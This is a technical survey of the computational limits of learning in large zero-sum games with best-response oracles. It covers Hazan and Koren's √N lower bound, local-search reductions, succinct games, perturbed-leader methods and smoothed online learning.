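Counterfactual regret minimization is fast because a poker strategy splits into separate decisions. Many large games lack this structure but have a quick way to find the best action against a known opponent. For example, if the opponent's choices determine the travel time on each road in a network, a shortest-path algorithm finds the fastest route without listing every route. Hazan and Koren showed that for a player who knows nothing else about the game, such a subroutine reduces the running time from about N to about √N, where N is the number of actions, and that no algorithm can do much better. If the actions are strings of 100 bits, √N is still about 10¹⁵.

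### Two oracles and what they make possible

In Hazan and Koren's model, the player cannot see the payoff table but can call two subroutines. The value oracle returns the payoff of any pair of actions. The best-response oracle takes the opponent's mixture, given as a list of actions with their probabilities, and may return any best reply to it.

Each oracle call takes one unit of time, but the player also has to write out the mixture it is asking about, so a mixture of a million actions takes about a million steps. This rule matters because in some games a single call with all N actions would reveal the solution.

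The table summarizes their four main theorems, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Time that is enough | Time that every algorithm needs |
|---|---|---|
| One player has average regret of at most ε against any opponent | √N/ε² | √N, even for a regret just below ½ |
| Two players find an ε-equilibrium of a zero-sum game | √N/ε² | √N, even to get within ¼ of the game's value |

The lower bounds also apply to randomized algorithms. For games, they apply to any algorithm that succeeds with probability greater than ⅔.

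Hazan and Koren's algorithm needs very little computation per round but many more rounds than multiplicative weights. With N actions, its average regret after T rounds is at most 40 N^(1/4) ln(NT)/√T. For 2¹⁰⁰ actions, this bound falls to 0.05 after about 1.2 × 10²⁵ rounds, while multiplicative weights needs fewer than 14,000. But at 10¹⁸ rounds per second, Hazan and Koren's algorithm would finish in four and a half months, while multiplicative weights, which updates every action's weight in each round, would take over 500 million years at 10¹⁸ updates per second.

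The constants in the bound are large. With a million actions, the bound is about 10¹² rounds, whereas multiplicative weights needs only about 2.8 billion weight updates in total. The new guarantee becomes better at roughly 200 billion actions, or later if we count the logarithmic work within each round. The algorithm may run faster in practice than the bound, but its running time still doubles with every two bits added to an action's description.

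### Tracking the leaders

After each round, the leader is the action with the lowest total loss so far. A player can find it with one call to the best-response oracle, by asking for the best reply to the opponent's past actions. Playing the current leader in every round can fail badly, even with two actions. Suppose A loses ½ and B loses 0 in the first round, and in every later round the leader loses 1 and the other action loses 0. The lead then switches every round, so a player who follows the leader loses 1 in every round from the second on. Always playing A, or always playing B, would lose only about ½ per round on average, so the player's average regret is about ½.

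A better approach is to run multiplicative weights on the actions that have led at some point. The best action in hindsight is the leader after the final round, so the player can ignore actions that never lead. If only L actions ever lead, the average regret can be of order √(L/T), up to logarithmic factors.

The player does not know in advance which actions will lead, and updating L weights in every round could be slow. Hazan and Koren's Leaders algorithm therefore keeps a buffer of the k most recent leaders. When the buffer is full, a new leader replaces the action that has gone longest without leading and takes over its weight. In each round the algorithm picks one action in the buffer at random, multiplies its loss by k, and updates only that action's weight. The resulting loss estimates are correct on average over the random choice, but they are noisier, so the algorithm needs about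 k times as many rounds.

The best buffer size depends on how often the lead changes. The algorithm runs copies with different buffer sizes and step sizes, and another copy of multiplicative weights chooses among them.

To see why recent leaders are enough, divide the game into epochs. An epoch ends once all the actions that had led by its first round have led for the last time. Now imagine a player who somehow knows which action will be leading at the end of each epoch, and plays that action throughout the epoch. This player does at least as well as the best single action. The proof is by induction on the number of epochs:

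1. With one epoch, the player plays the final leader throughout, so the two losses are equal.
2. With more epochs, suppose the player has done at least as well as the leader at the end of the next-to-last epoch. That leader had the lowest total loss at the time, so the player has also done at least as well as the eventual winner up to that point.
3. In the last epoch, the player plays the eventual winner and so has the same loss.

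The real algorithm therefore only needs low regret within each epoch against the action that leads at the epoch's end. That action first led in or before the epoch's first round, so a large enough buffer contains it throughout the epoch.

### Sampling when there are many leaders

If nearly every action leads at some point, L is close to N and the Leaders algorithm alone helps little. Hazan and Koren deal with this by drawing somewhat more than √N actions at random. If all the actions are ranked by the last round in which they lead, latest first, the best action in hindsight comes first, and at least one of the drawn actions is very likely to be among the top √N. With a million actions, each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top 1,000, so the chance that 5,000 draws all miss is only 0.7%.

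Suppose one of the sampled actions, x, is in the top √N and leads for the last time in round T₀. Up to that round, multiplicative weights on the sample has low regret compared with x, which is the best action so far. After round T₀, at most √N different actions lead, so the Leaders algorithm has low regret for the rest of the game. Because the player doesn't know T₀ in advance, it runs both methods from the start and uses multiplicative weights to choose between them.

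A larger sample takes more computation but leaves fewer leaders to track afterward. A sample of s actions leaves roughly N/s leaders, and the sum s + N/s is smallest when s = √N.

In a zero-sum game, both players run this algorithm and use their own best-response oracles to find the leaders. Since the opponent can now react to the player's choices, each player draws one random action to play and separate random actions to update the weights. Low regret then gives an approximate equilibrium by the usual averaging argument.

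### Finding the only peak

The proof that solving games takes time √N starts from the problem of searching for a peak. The strings of d bits are the corners of a d-dimensional cube, and two corners are neighbors if their strings differ in one bit. Each corner has a whole-number height f. Only one corner, the peak, is at least as high as all its neighbors. A searcher can look up one height at a time and must determine whether the peak's height is even or odd.

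Every corner except the peak has a higher neighbor, so a searcher who keeps moving to higher neighbors must reach the peak, but the climb can be extremely long. Aldous (1983), in *Minimization Algorithms and Random Walk on the d-Cube*, proved that even the best randomized method can need about 2^(d/2) lookups.

Aldous built the hard examples from a random walk, which starts at a random corner and moves to a random neighbor at each step. The starting corner is the peak, and the later the walk first visits a corner, the lower that corner is. No other corner can be a local peak, because the walk first reached it from a neighbor it had visited earlier. One can control the parity by doubling all the heights and then either adding 1 to the peak or leaving it unchanged.

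Aaronson, in *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments*, explains why this is difficult. After on the order of d log d steps, a random walk is almost equally likely to be anywhere on the cube. So a corner first reached after a trillion steps gives almost no clue to where the walk started. The searcher can retrace the walk one corner at a time or jump to random corners, hoping to land much closer to the start.

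The best strategy is to look up about 2^(d/2) random corners and climb from the highest one. Only about 2^(d/2) corners are likely to be higher, which limits the length of the climb. Hazan and Koren's algorithm similarly samples √N actions and then tracks the remaining leaders.

Aaronson proved a lower bound of order 2^(d/2)/d² lookups for randomized searchers. Zhang then showed in *New upper and lower bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search* that the exact order is 2^(d/2)√d. Deterministic searchers can need many more lookups, of order 2ᵈ/√d. Quantum computers need fewer, of order 2^(d/3)d^(1/6), but this is still exponential.

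### From the peak to a game

Hazan and Koren turn this search into a zero-sum game in which each player names a corner. The payoff is 1 if the maximizer's corner is higher than the minimizer's and 0 otherwise, except when both players name the peak. In that case, the payoff is ¼ if its height is even and ¾ if it is odd. This resembles the game of naming the larger number, except that a largest number exists and the players have to find it.

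With d = 2, there are four corners. Let f(00) = 0, f(01) = f(10) = 1 and f(11) = 2. The peak is 11, and its height is even. The payoffs are:

| Maximizer's corner | Minimizer plays 00 | Minimizer plays 01 | Minimizer plays 10 | Minimizer plays 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |

Both players should name the peak. If the maximizer switched to another corner, the payoff would fall from ¼ to 0, and if the minimizer switched, it would rise to 1. The value of the game is therefore ¼. If f(11) were 3 instead of 2, only the last entry in the table would change, but the value would become ¾. The same holds for any d, so a player who estimates the value with an error of less than ¼ can tell whether the peak's height is even or odd.

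The best-response oracle has to give correct answers without giving the peak away. Hazan and Koren's oracle looks at the corners in the mixture and all their neighbors, and returns the highest. There are two cases:

- If the mixture does not contain the peak, its highest corner has a higher neighbor. The oracle's answer is therefore higher than everything in the mixture. This earns the maximizer 1, the most it can get, and holds the minimizer's loss to 0. Naming the peak would do equally well but no better.
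- If the mixture contains the peak, the oracle returns the peak, which is a best reply to any mixture.

In the small game, 01, 10 and 11 are all best replies to 00, but the oracle returns 01 or 10. Given either of those, it returns 11, so a player who starts at 00 reaches the peak in two calls. On a 100-dimensional cube, each call still moves the player only one step up, and the climb can take an extremely large number of calls.

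Suppose a player has named S different corners in calls to the two oracles. Someone with access only to the heights could answer these calls by looking up each named corner and its d neighbors, which takes at most (d + 1)S lookups. By Aaronson's bound, (d + 1)S must be at least of order 2^(d/2)/d², so S must be at least of order 2^(d/2)/d³, or √N/(log N)³, since N = 2ᵈ. Naming S corners takes at least S steps, so the same lower bound applies to the running time.

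The lower bound for regret follows, because two players who achieved low regret faster than this could use the same algorithm to estimate the value of the game.

### A simpler proof for regret

Hazan and Koren also prove the regret bound directly, without the logarithmic factors. Suppose there are a million actions, divided into 1,000 numbered blocks of 1,000. One randomly chosen action in each block is good, and the player doesn't know which. The player's loss is 0 if both players choose good actions and the player's block is the same as the opponent's or later. Otherwise the loss is 1.

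In round t, the opponent plays the good action from block t. The good action in the last block therefore has no loss in any of the 1,000 rounds. After round t, the player has seen the good actions from the first t blocks, but these all lose in later rounds. To avoid a loss in the next round, the player must find a good action that the opponent has not yet played.

The best-response oracle doesn't help with this. If a mixture contains good actions, the oracle can correctly reply with the one from the latest block, which is already in the mixture. The player has to search the blocks with the value oracle, and finding the good action in a block takes about 500 lookups on average. Hazan and Koren prove that a player whose expected average regret is below ½ must examine at least √N/4 actions on average. This is only 250 in the example, but about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ if there are 2¹⁰⁰ actions. They also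 adapt the proof to binary classification, where the loss on one label determines the loss on the other.

Both proofs use ties. The good action in the last block is also a correct reply to any mixture, so a more helpful oracle could reveal it in the first call. But ties are not essential to the regret bound. Suppose good actions lose slightly more the further they are ahead of the opponent's good action, and an action that isn't good loses slightly less than 1 when the opponent plays the same action. Then the best reply to any mixture is always an action in the mixture, so the player still learns nothing new from it.

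### Lipschitz losses in many dimensions

The same difficulty arises with continuous actions. For Lipschitz losses on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, the grid method takes time exponential in the dimension d. Hazan and Koren showed that when the losses can be nonconvex, a best-response oracle does not remove this exponential dependence on d.

Their proof places N = 2ᵈ discrete actions at the corners of the cube. A point x inside the cube represents d biased coins, where coin k lands on 1 with probability xₖ. The d results are the coordinates of a corner. Let F(x) be the expected loss of that corner, divided by √d.

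F has three useful properties:

- Changing one coordinate changes F at a rate of at most 1/√d. The length of the gradient is therefore at most 1, and F never changes by more than the distance moved.
- F is linear in each coordinate separately, so its minimum over the cube occurs at a corner. An oracle for the 2ᵈ corners therefore works for the whole cube.
- A player can turn any point into a corner by tossing the coins. The expected loss stays the same, apart from the factor √d.

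A fast algorithm for Lipschitz losses would therefore give a fast algorithm for any set of 2ᵈ actions, which is impossible, so the running time is at least of order 2^(d/2) divided by a polynomial in d. Hazan and Koren state this bound for an average regret below ½, but F is never larger than 1/√d, so their argument applies only to an average regret below 1/(2√d), which is 0.05 in 100 dimensions.

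These functions are not convex. With d = 2, suppose the corner (1, 1) has a loss of 0 and the other corners have a loss of 1. Then F(x) = (1 − x₁x₂)/√2, which curves downward along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). For convex Lipschitz losses, some regret bounds do not depend on the dimension.

### Why random examples are easier

The same oracle is far more useful when the opponent's actions are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution, as is usual in statistical learning. The player collects m random examples and asks the oracle for the action with the lowest average loss on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average loss of a given action on the examples differs from its true expected loss by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). Adding this up over all N actions, every average is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

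m ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

The action the oracle returns is then within 2ε of the best. For 2¹⁰⁰ actions, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 15,000 examples and a single call are enough. Hazan and Koren describe the gap between log N here and √N in online learning as exponential. An action that did well on past examples will keep doing well if the distribution stays the same. In the game with 1,000 blocks, by contrast, the good actions the opponent has revealed are the ones about to fail.

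Hazan and Koren count all computation, while more recent work counts only the oracle calls. The learners in this work predict labels and know the class of functions only through the oracle. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) considers an oracle that returns a function with the fewest errors on a list of labeled examples. Any learner who makes finitely many calls can be forced to make on the order of 2ᴸ mistakes on average, where L is the Littlestone dimension. A learner who knows the class never needs to make more than L. When L is 20, 2ᴸ is about a million.

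The same three researchers studied the trade-off between calls and regret in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026). If a learner makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q much smaller than √T, its regret can be of order T/Q even when L is 1. A learner with a fixed number of calls therefore cannot achieve vanishing average regret. They also give an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √T for a fixed L. It makes order T^(V+1) calls, where V is the VC dimension, whereas the exponent in earlier methods was itself exponential in L. The algorithm saves calls by discarding label sequences that no function in the class could produce.

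How the oracle breaks ties also matters in this setting. In *Tradeoffs*, the adversary may choose which of several equally accurate functions the oracle returns. *An Exponential Deterministic–Randomized Gap in ERM-Oracle Complexity for Thresholds* (2026) studies thresholds on a set of points whose order the learner does not know. Randomized learners need a number of oracle calls proportional to the Littlestone dimension, while deterministic learners need exponentially many. The paper treats how the oracle chooses among valid answers as a separate factor in a problem's difficulty.

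### Short descriptions of good strategies

The √N bound applies when the player has only black-box access to the game. In practice, a player often has a short program that computes the payoffs and could study the program instead of just running it, which might make such games easier.

Writing down a good strategy, at least, is never the obstacle. Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved that each player has a nearly optimal strategy that chooses uniformly from a short list of actions, possibly with repeats. If the opponent has N actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a list of length

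k > ln N / (2ε²)

is enough to get within ε of the value. Ingo Althöfer proved the same result independently.

To prove this, we draw a list of k actions at random from an optimal mixed strategy. Against any one opposing action, the list's average payoff is worse than the value by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2kε²), again by Hoeffding's inequality. This is less than 1/N for the given k. The expected number of opposing actions that do this well against the list is therefore less than 1, so at least one list has no such opposing action.

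For 2¹⁰⁰ actions and ε = 0.05, the list contains 13,863 strings of 100 bits, or about 170 kilobytes. A player given such lists for both sides could check them with two calls to a best-response oracle, each testing whether any action does better against one of the lists. Finding the lists without knowing the program can still take time of order √N.

Lipton and Young apply their theorem to a game in which one player picks a circuit and the other picks an input to test it on. Suppose a problem on n-bit strings requires circuits of size C, and let s be at most C/27n. For large enough n, there is a list of 9s inputs, drawn from the 2ⁿ possible ones, on which every circuit of size s gets at least a sixth of the answers wrong.

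### Games that a short program describes

Some games with short programs are hard because their best responses are hard to compute. For example, suppose the maximizer assigns true or false to each variable in a logical formula and earns 1 if the formula is then true and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the minimizer does. The value of the game is 1 if some assignment makes the formula true and 0 if none does. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated the value of every such game would therefore imply that P = NP.

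Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, in *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, worked out how this difficulty depends on the precision required:

| Task, given a short program for the payoffs | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Compute the exact value | Complete for EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time |
| Approximate the value to within a small fixed amount ε | Complete for a version of the class S₂ᵖ; polynomial time with randomness and a subroutine for NP problems |
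| Approximate the value to within a fixed percentage | Possible with a polynomial amount of memory; harder than the previous task under standard assumptions |

Computing the exact value provably takes more than polynomial time, because the problem is EXP-complete and P is known to differ from EXP. The proof of EXP-completeness turns a huge circuit into a game. For each of the circuit's m wires, the maximizer has one action for the wire carrying 1 and another for it carrying 0. The minimizer has actions that penalize unequal probabilities across wires, violations of the circuit's rules, and a final output of 0. The maximizer can avoid a loss exactly when the circuit outputs 1.

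This hardness depends on requiring extreme precision. The maximizer can always hold its loss to 1/(2m) by spreading its probability evenly over all 2m actions. If m is exponentially large, that loss is too small to distinguish from zero in an approximate solution.

The class S₂ᵖ describes how hard approximation to within ε is. It contains the problems that a judge can settle in polynomial time by reading one argument for each side. The correct side always has an argument that wins against anything the other side could write. The hardest problems in S₂ᵖ are at least as hard as any in NP.

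Percentage errors are harder to control because the value may be tiny. The algorithm then has to distinguish a value of 0 from one of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, although both are within any reasonable ε of 0.

Fortnow and colleagues' algorithm for approximation to within ε runs multiplicative weights without ever writing down the weights. After t rounds, the weight of each action depends only on the opponent's t past actions. The algorithm stores these actions and calculates a weight only when it needs one. Each round then has two steps:

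1. To draw actions in proportion to their weights, the algorithm imagines that each action holds a number of lottery tickets proportional to its weight. Checking that a ticket is valid is easy, and a subroutine for NP problems makes it possible to draw a valid ticket uniformly at random.
2. To find a good reply for the opponent, the algorithm draws a moderate number of actions in this way. It then uses the NP subroutine and binary search to find the reply that does best against the sample.

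After order log N/ε² rounds, the average strategies are nearly optimal. The algorithm uses the NP subroutine once more to check them, so it may occasionally report failure but never returns a wrong answer. No one knows whether a deterministic algorithm could do the same, but Fortnow and colleagues showed that one would settle a longstanding question about circuit size.

This algorithm does not contradict the √N bound, because the NP subroutine can analyze the program and do more than find best responses. In particular, it can sample actions in proportion to their weights. A player who could do this efficiently would need only on the order of log N rounds. A best-response oracle returns a single action, which gives little information about the weights of the others. Methods that add random noise before each oracle call can simulate this sampling, but only in games with suitable structure.

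If P equaled NP, the NP subroutine would run in polynomial time, and so would the whole algorithm on games with short programs. A proof that their equilibria are hard to approximate would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. Hazan and Koren could prove their bound without any complexity assumption only because their players cannot read the program.

### When best responses are easy to compute

The most relevant case for learning is a game in which a short program computes both the payoffs and the best responses. The game of naming the higher corner has this property whenever a short program computes the height f, because finding a best response only requires looking at neighbors. A fast algorithm for approximating the value of all such games would give the parity of the peak's height, and it could also be used to locate the peak. Replacing f by 2f plus the k-th bit of the corner keeps the same peak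 and makes the parity of its height equal to the peak's k-th bit, so d games reveal all d bits. Finding the only peak of a function that a short program computes is a special case of local search, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

Hazan and Koren also cite a 1990 result by Avrim Blum, who constructed a class of functions that is hard to learn online under certain cryptographic assumptions. A learner given random examples can learn the same class in polynomial time if it can use prediction rules from outside the class. Under these assumptions, online learning can therefore be hard even when a related optimization problem is easy and no part of the class is hidden in a black box.

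The double oracle algorithm, a popular method, starts with a few actions for each player and solves the small game they form. It then adds each player's best response to the other's strategy and repeats until neither best response is an improvement. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that this can take exponentially many repetitions in games with explicit rules. The result holds however the algorithm breaks ties in games where players see only part of a changing state, but it requires worst-case tie-breaking in games written out as a tree, like small versions of poker.

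The result for game trees shows that a method can be slow on a game that is not itself hard, since counterfactual regret minimization handles such games efficiently when the players have perfect recall. It uses the structure of the tree directly, while the double oracle algorithm gets information about that structure only through best responses.

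## Large games that can still be learned efficiently

The √N bound applies to a player who knows nothing about how the actions relate to one another, but many large games have structure that the player can use. If losses are linear or convex in a short list of numbers, for example, the number of actions hardly matters. To learn efficiently in other games, the player needs a stronger oracle, an opponent whose choices are partly random, or a class of functions with a small Littlestone dimension.

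### Gradient steps for convex losses

Suppose each action is a point in a convex set of diameter D, and each round's loss is a convex function whose gradient has length at most G. In online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analyzed in 2003, the player takes a small step against the gradient g of the latest loss. If the step leaves the set, the player moves to the nearest point inside it.

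The proof tracks the distance between the player's point x and the best fixed point x*. With step size η, one round changes the squared distance as follows:

new distance² ≤ old distance² − 2η g·(x − x*) + η²G².

Because the loss is convex, the player's regret in that round is at most g·(x − x*). A round with high regret therefore brings the player closer to x*, which can't go on for long. Adding up all T rounds gives

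regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals DG√T for the best choice of η.

This saves a lot of computation in high dimensions. On the 100-dimensional cube, the grid method needed 46,052 rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1, and each round updated 10¹⁰⁰ weights. If the losses are also convex, gradient descent applies with D = 10 and G = 1, so it needs 10,000 rounds and updates only 100 numbers in each. When the payoff of a zero-sum game is convex for the minimizer and concave for the maximizer, both players can run this method and average their points. These averages form an approximate equilibrium in which each player plays a single point.

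In any finite game, a player's expected loss is linear in the probabilities of their N actions, but working with those probabilities means updating N numbers at each step. The method saves time only if a short list of numbers describes each action and the loss is convex in those numbers. Without convexity, the gradient may point away from x*, and the proof fails.

The √T rate is the best possible in general, because an opponent who tosses coins can force regret of that order.

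### Shortest paths with random delays

Some games have discrete action sets but still have linear losses. Suppose a router sends messages from the southwest corner to the northeast corner of a grid of 50 by 50 blocks, and the messages always move north or east. There are about 10²⁹ routes but only 5,100 links. In each round, an opponent sets a delay between 0 and 1 millisecond on every link, and the router's loss is the total delay on its route.

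Always taking the route with the lowest total delay so far can fail, because an opponent can keep changing which route leads. In a method called follow the perturbed leader, the router instead adds a random number between 0 and B to each link's total past delay, then takes the shortest route under these altered totals. James Hannan introduced the method in 1957, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala later developed it for problems like this one.

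The regret bound has two parts:

1. Imagine a router that also knows the current round's delays when it chooses. If there were no noise, it would do at least as well as the best fixed route. The noise on a route of 100 links is at most 100B, so the regret is at most 100B.
2. The real router doesn't know the current delays. Including them would shift each link's altered total by at most 1, which is small compared with the noise. The chance that this affects the choice of route is effectively at most 5,100/B, and a worse choice costs at most 100 milliseconds.

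The regret over T rounds is therefore at most 100B + 510,000 T/B. With the best choice of B, the average regret falls to at most 5 milliseconds after about 8.2 million rounds. Each shortest-path calculation processes each link once, so the run takes about 4 × 10¹⁰ steps. Multiplicative weights on the routes would need only about 13,400 rounds but more than 10³³ weight updates.

The method requires losses to add up over the links, so it would not work if the delay depended on particular combinations of links. The player must also be able to find the best action for any set of totals, which is easy for shortest paths but NP-hard for some other problems, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities.

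### Why the noise has to be shared

A player could instead add independent noise to each of the N actions. This would also give low regret, but drawing N random numbers takes as long as updating N weights. A best-response oracle would not help, because it only finds the best reply to a mixture of the opponent's actions, and independent noise does not correspond to any such mixture.

In the routing example, 5,100 random numbers are enough to perturb all 10²⁹ routes. Routes that share many links get similar noise, but the proof still holds because it requires only that the noise hide the effect of one more round, not that it be independent across routes.

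The same idea can work for actions that are 100-bit strings, with one random number per bit. An ordinary best-response oracle is then enough if the opponent has suitable actions. For example, if one of the opponent's actions penalizes only strings whose seventh bit is 1, the player can add noise to that bit by pretending the opponent played that action a random number of times. In 2017, Miroslav Dudík and colleagues worked out general conditions for sharing random numbers across actions in this way and applied them to auctions. The approach fails in the game of naming the higher corner because none of the opponent's actions isolates a single bit.

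### Nonconvex losses with a perturbed oracle

Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, assume a stronger oracle that accepts the noise directly. The player's action is a point w with d coordinates, and the losses are Lipschitz but need not be convex. In each round the player draws d random numbers σ and asks the oracle for the point that minimizes

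total past loss − σ·w.

With nonconvex losses, a single new round can move the lowest point from one valley to another far away. The noise makes such jumps rare. In one dimension, suppose w lies between 0 and D and each loss changes at a rate of at most G. A larger σ pushes the chosen point to the right, and raising σ by 2G always outweighs the effect of one new loss. The new loss can therefore cause a long jump only for a narrow range of σ. If σ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/η, the expected distance between one choice and the next is at most 2ηGD, and

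regret ≤ D/η + 2ηG²DT.

The best η makes this about 2.8 GD√T.

In more dimensions, movement in one coordinate can change the loss in ways that noise in another coordinate does not control. Agarwal and colleagues proved that regret grows as T^(2/3) times a polynomial in d. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019), in *Online Non-Convex Learning*, improved this to order d^(3/2)√T, so halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds instead of eight. They looked at the coordinates that account for a reasonable share of the total movement, for which moderate noise is enough.

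The learner has to randomize, because Suggala and Netrapalli proved that no deterministic algorithm can achieve vanishing average regret on nonconvex losses. In the game with payoff (x − y)², for example, a minimizer who can predict the maximizer's choice of x can play y = x every round and hold the payoff to 0. But for any sequence of y, at least one of the fixed choices x = 1 and x = −1 would have earned an average of 1 or more per round. So replacing the noise with a penalty that keeps the solution near zero, the usual alternative for convex losses, can't work in general.

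Two players with such oracles can find an approximate equilibrium of a nonconvex game, including the game used to train a generative adversarial network. Each player's mixed strategy is to pick one of its past points at random, so in the adversarial network game each side ends up with a long list of networks instead of one.

#### What the oracle has to do

Agarwal and colleagues explain that the method doesn't contradict the √N bound, because the bound assumes an oracle that can't add a linear term. The two seem to conflict because any game with 2ᵈ actions can be placed on the corners of a d-dimensional cube. In the game of naming the higher corner, an ordinary oracle can answer with a neighbor of the corners already known. With the linear term, the oracle must use the random numbers to choose among all the higher corners, and the right one may be anywhere in the cube.

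Adding a linear term to a nonconvex function can make it harder to minimize, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that it should not. Their claim is plausible for neural networks, where finding the lowest point is already hard in the worst case. In the corner game, however, ordinary best responses are easy to compute, while computing perturbed ones is at least as hard as finding the peak. If perturbed best responses were also easy to compute, the method would find the peak quickly.

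The oracle must also be accurate. In Suggala and Netrapalli's bound, an oracle error of α adds about α to the average regret, but the oracle minimizes the total loss over all past rounds. After 10,000 rounds with losses between 0 and 1, that total can be as large as 10,000, and an error of 0.05 is one part in 200,000 of it. Suggala and Netrapalli justify assuming such an oracle by noting that stochastic gradient descent seems to find approximate global optima for deep networks reasonably quickly. This is encouraging, but it concerns training on fixed data and does not guarantee this level of accuracy in a game.

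Players can also save time by making many oracle calls in parallel. In *Follow the Perturbed Leader*, Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) have each player guess the next loss from earlier ones, which works well when both players change their strategies slowly. For smooth games, T oracle calls give an accuracy of order 1/√T, and the players can make them in √T batches of √T calls each. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 100 batches of 100 calls instead of 10,000 calls in a row. The number of rounds is therefore manageable for Lipschitz losses, and the main open question is how often a real optimizer can replace the oracle.

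### Opponents whose choices are slightly random

Worst-case opponents often have to choose their actions with extreme precision. For example, the adversary who defeats a threshold learner picks the exact midpoint of a shrinking interval. Real data usually contains noise, such as measurement error, which limits how precisely an opponent can choose it.

The standard model is a classification game in which the opponent picks a point and its label, and the learner predicts the label using a class of functions. The opponent is σ-smooth if it draws each point from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution. It may change its distribution after every round and choose labels freely. If σ = 1, every point is an independent draw from the base distribution. As σ approaches 0, the opponent becomes almost unrestricted.

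If the base distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and σ = 0.01, the opponent must spread its choice over a set of total length at least 0.01. It can halve the interval of possible thresholds about six times before many of its points start to miss it.

Block, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, give a short proof of why smoothness helps:

1. Before each round, draw k points from the base distribution.
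2. Accept each point with a probability equal to σ times the ratio of the opponent's density to the base density there. This is never more than 1, and on average it is σ.
3. Let the opponent's point be a random one of the accepted points. It then has exactly the distribution the opponent wanted.

The chance that no point is accepted is at most e^(−σk). With σ = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, k = 1,152 is enough for a point to be accepted in every round with probability 99%. The opponent's 1,000 points are then among about 1.15 million purely random ones, so the learner faces something close to ordinary random data.

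If the learner knows the base distribution and has unlimited computing time, its regret can be of order √(dT log(T/σ)), where d is now the VC dimension of the class. Thresholds, which are impossible to learn against a worst-case opponent, become easy to learn. But the algorithm runs multiplicative weights on a huge list of representative functions, and its running time grows as a power of 1/σ, with an exponent that increases with d.

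#### Fake examples as noise

Efficient algorithms use an empirical-risk oracle, which returns a function that makes the fewest errors on a list of labeled examples. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022) perturbs the leader by adding fake examples to the list. In each round, the learner draws about n points from the base distribution, labels them by tossing coins, and calls the oracle once on the real and fake examples combined. As with the links in a network, a moderate number of random choices perturbs every function in the class.

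The fake examples work as noise because they resemble the opponent's. They add about √(dn) to the learner's total regret, but they limit how much the newest real example changes its expected loss each round to about √(d/(nσ)). The best balance is n = T/√σ, which gives regret of order √(dT/√σ), up to logarithmic factors. Block and colleagues independently found a similar method that gives the fake examples random weights, with regret of order √(dT/σ).

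The next table shows roughly how many rounds it takes to reach an average regret of 0.05 when d = 10, leaving out constants and smaller factors.

| Smoothness σ | Unlimited computing time | Haghtalab and colleagues' efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18,000 | 40,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 55,000 | 4 million |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 280,000 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ |

The last row is more realistic than it may look. Suppose the opponent picks a point with 100 coordinates between 0 and 1, and noise spreads each coordinate over an interval of length 0.1. The resulting density can be 10¹⁰⁰ times that of the uniform distribution, so σ is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An opponent with modest noise in every coordinate can therefore be almost as hard for the efficient algorithm to handle as an unrestricted one.

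Block and colleagues proved that part of this gap is unavoidable. If there are only 1/σ possible points, even an opponent who always picks the same one is σ-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution, so smoothness does not restrict the opponent. Hazan and Koren's argument then applies with 1/σ in place of N, so any algorithm that keeps its regret below T/200 needs time of order 1/√σ, up to logarithmic factors. Haghtalab and colleagues proved, for classes of VC dimension d, that a running time of order √(d/σ) or less is not enough to get regret much below √(T√(d/σ)).

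With unlimited computing time, regret depends on the logarithm of 1/σ, while the regret of efficient algorithms depends on a power of 1/σ, which is an exponential gap. Both lower bounds apply to learners who must choose a function from the class before they see the point, as a player in a game normally does. Block and colleagues left open how well efficient learners can do if they can see the point first and make any prediction they like.

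#### When the base distribution is unknown

The 2022 algorithms need to sample from the base distribution, which a learner often doesn't know. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. In each round, its learner reuses the points it has already seen, gives each a fresh random weight, and makes one oracle call. It does not need to know σ or the number of rounds. Its regret is of order d√(T/σ), up to logarithmic factors, even if no function in the class fits all the labels.

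This is within a factor of about √d of the best possible regret when the base distribution is unknown, so the exponential gap disappears, but only because the problem is harder for every learner. Block and colleagues had shown that without knowledge of the base distribution, an opponent can force a regret of T/2 on thresholds for the first 1/σ rounds, however much computing power the learner has. This is a million rounds when σ = 10⁻⁶.

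*Agnostic Smoothed Online Regression with Adversarial Responses* (2026), which appeared a month before Voitovych and colleagues' paper, determined the best possible regret for predicting real numbers and left open whether a perturbed-leader method could be efficient for this task. Voitovych and colleagues extend their algorithm to real-valued predictions by averaging several perturbed answers.

When σ = 1, only the losses are adversarial. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (2026) studies this case for a learner who chooses among K actions after seeing a random context. Its algorithm achieves regret that grows as T^(2/3) with K oracle calls per round, and it does not need access to the distribution of contexts.

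### Classes of small Littlestone dimension

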